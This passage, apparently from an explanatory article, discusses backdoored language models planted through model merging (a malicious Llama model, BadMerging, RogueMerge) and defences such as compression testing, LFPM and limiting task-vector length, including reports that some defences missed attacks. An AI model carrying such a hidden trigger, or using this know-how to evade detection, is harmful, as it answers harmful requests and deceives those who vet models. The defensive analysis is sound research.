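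The malicious model's delicate position may also let a defender detect it without the trigger. When Chen and colleagues compressed their malicious Llama model by storing its weights less precisely, it answered 72.5% of harmful requests without the trigger and 91.7% with it. A defender could compress a downloaded model and check whether it still refuses harmful requests. They would need to compress a trusted model the same way for comparison, since compression might weaken safety training in ordinary models too.

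None of this deals with BadMerging, whose malicious model does not depend on such a position. LFPM's extra model has been the most effective defence against it in tests so far, but researchers have tried it only on image classifiers. Limiting the length of task vectors, a method borrowed from federated learning, might weaken attacks that rely on amplification, but it would not stop a trigger that already works on the clean models in the merge. It may not stop RogueMerge either, since Zhang, He and colleagues report that existing defences either missed their attack or made the merged model much less useful.
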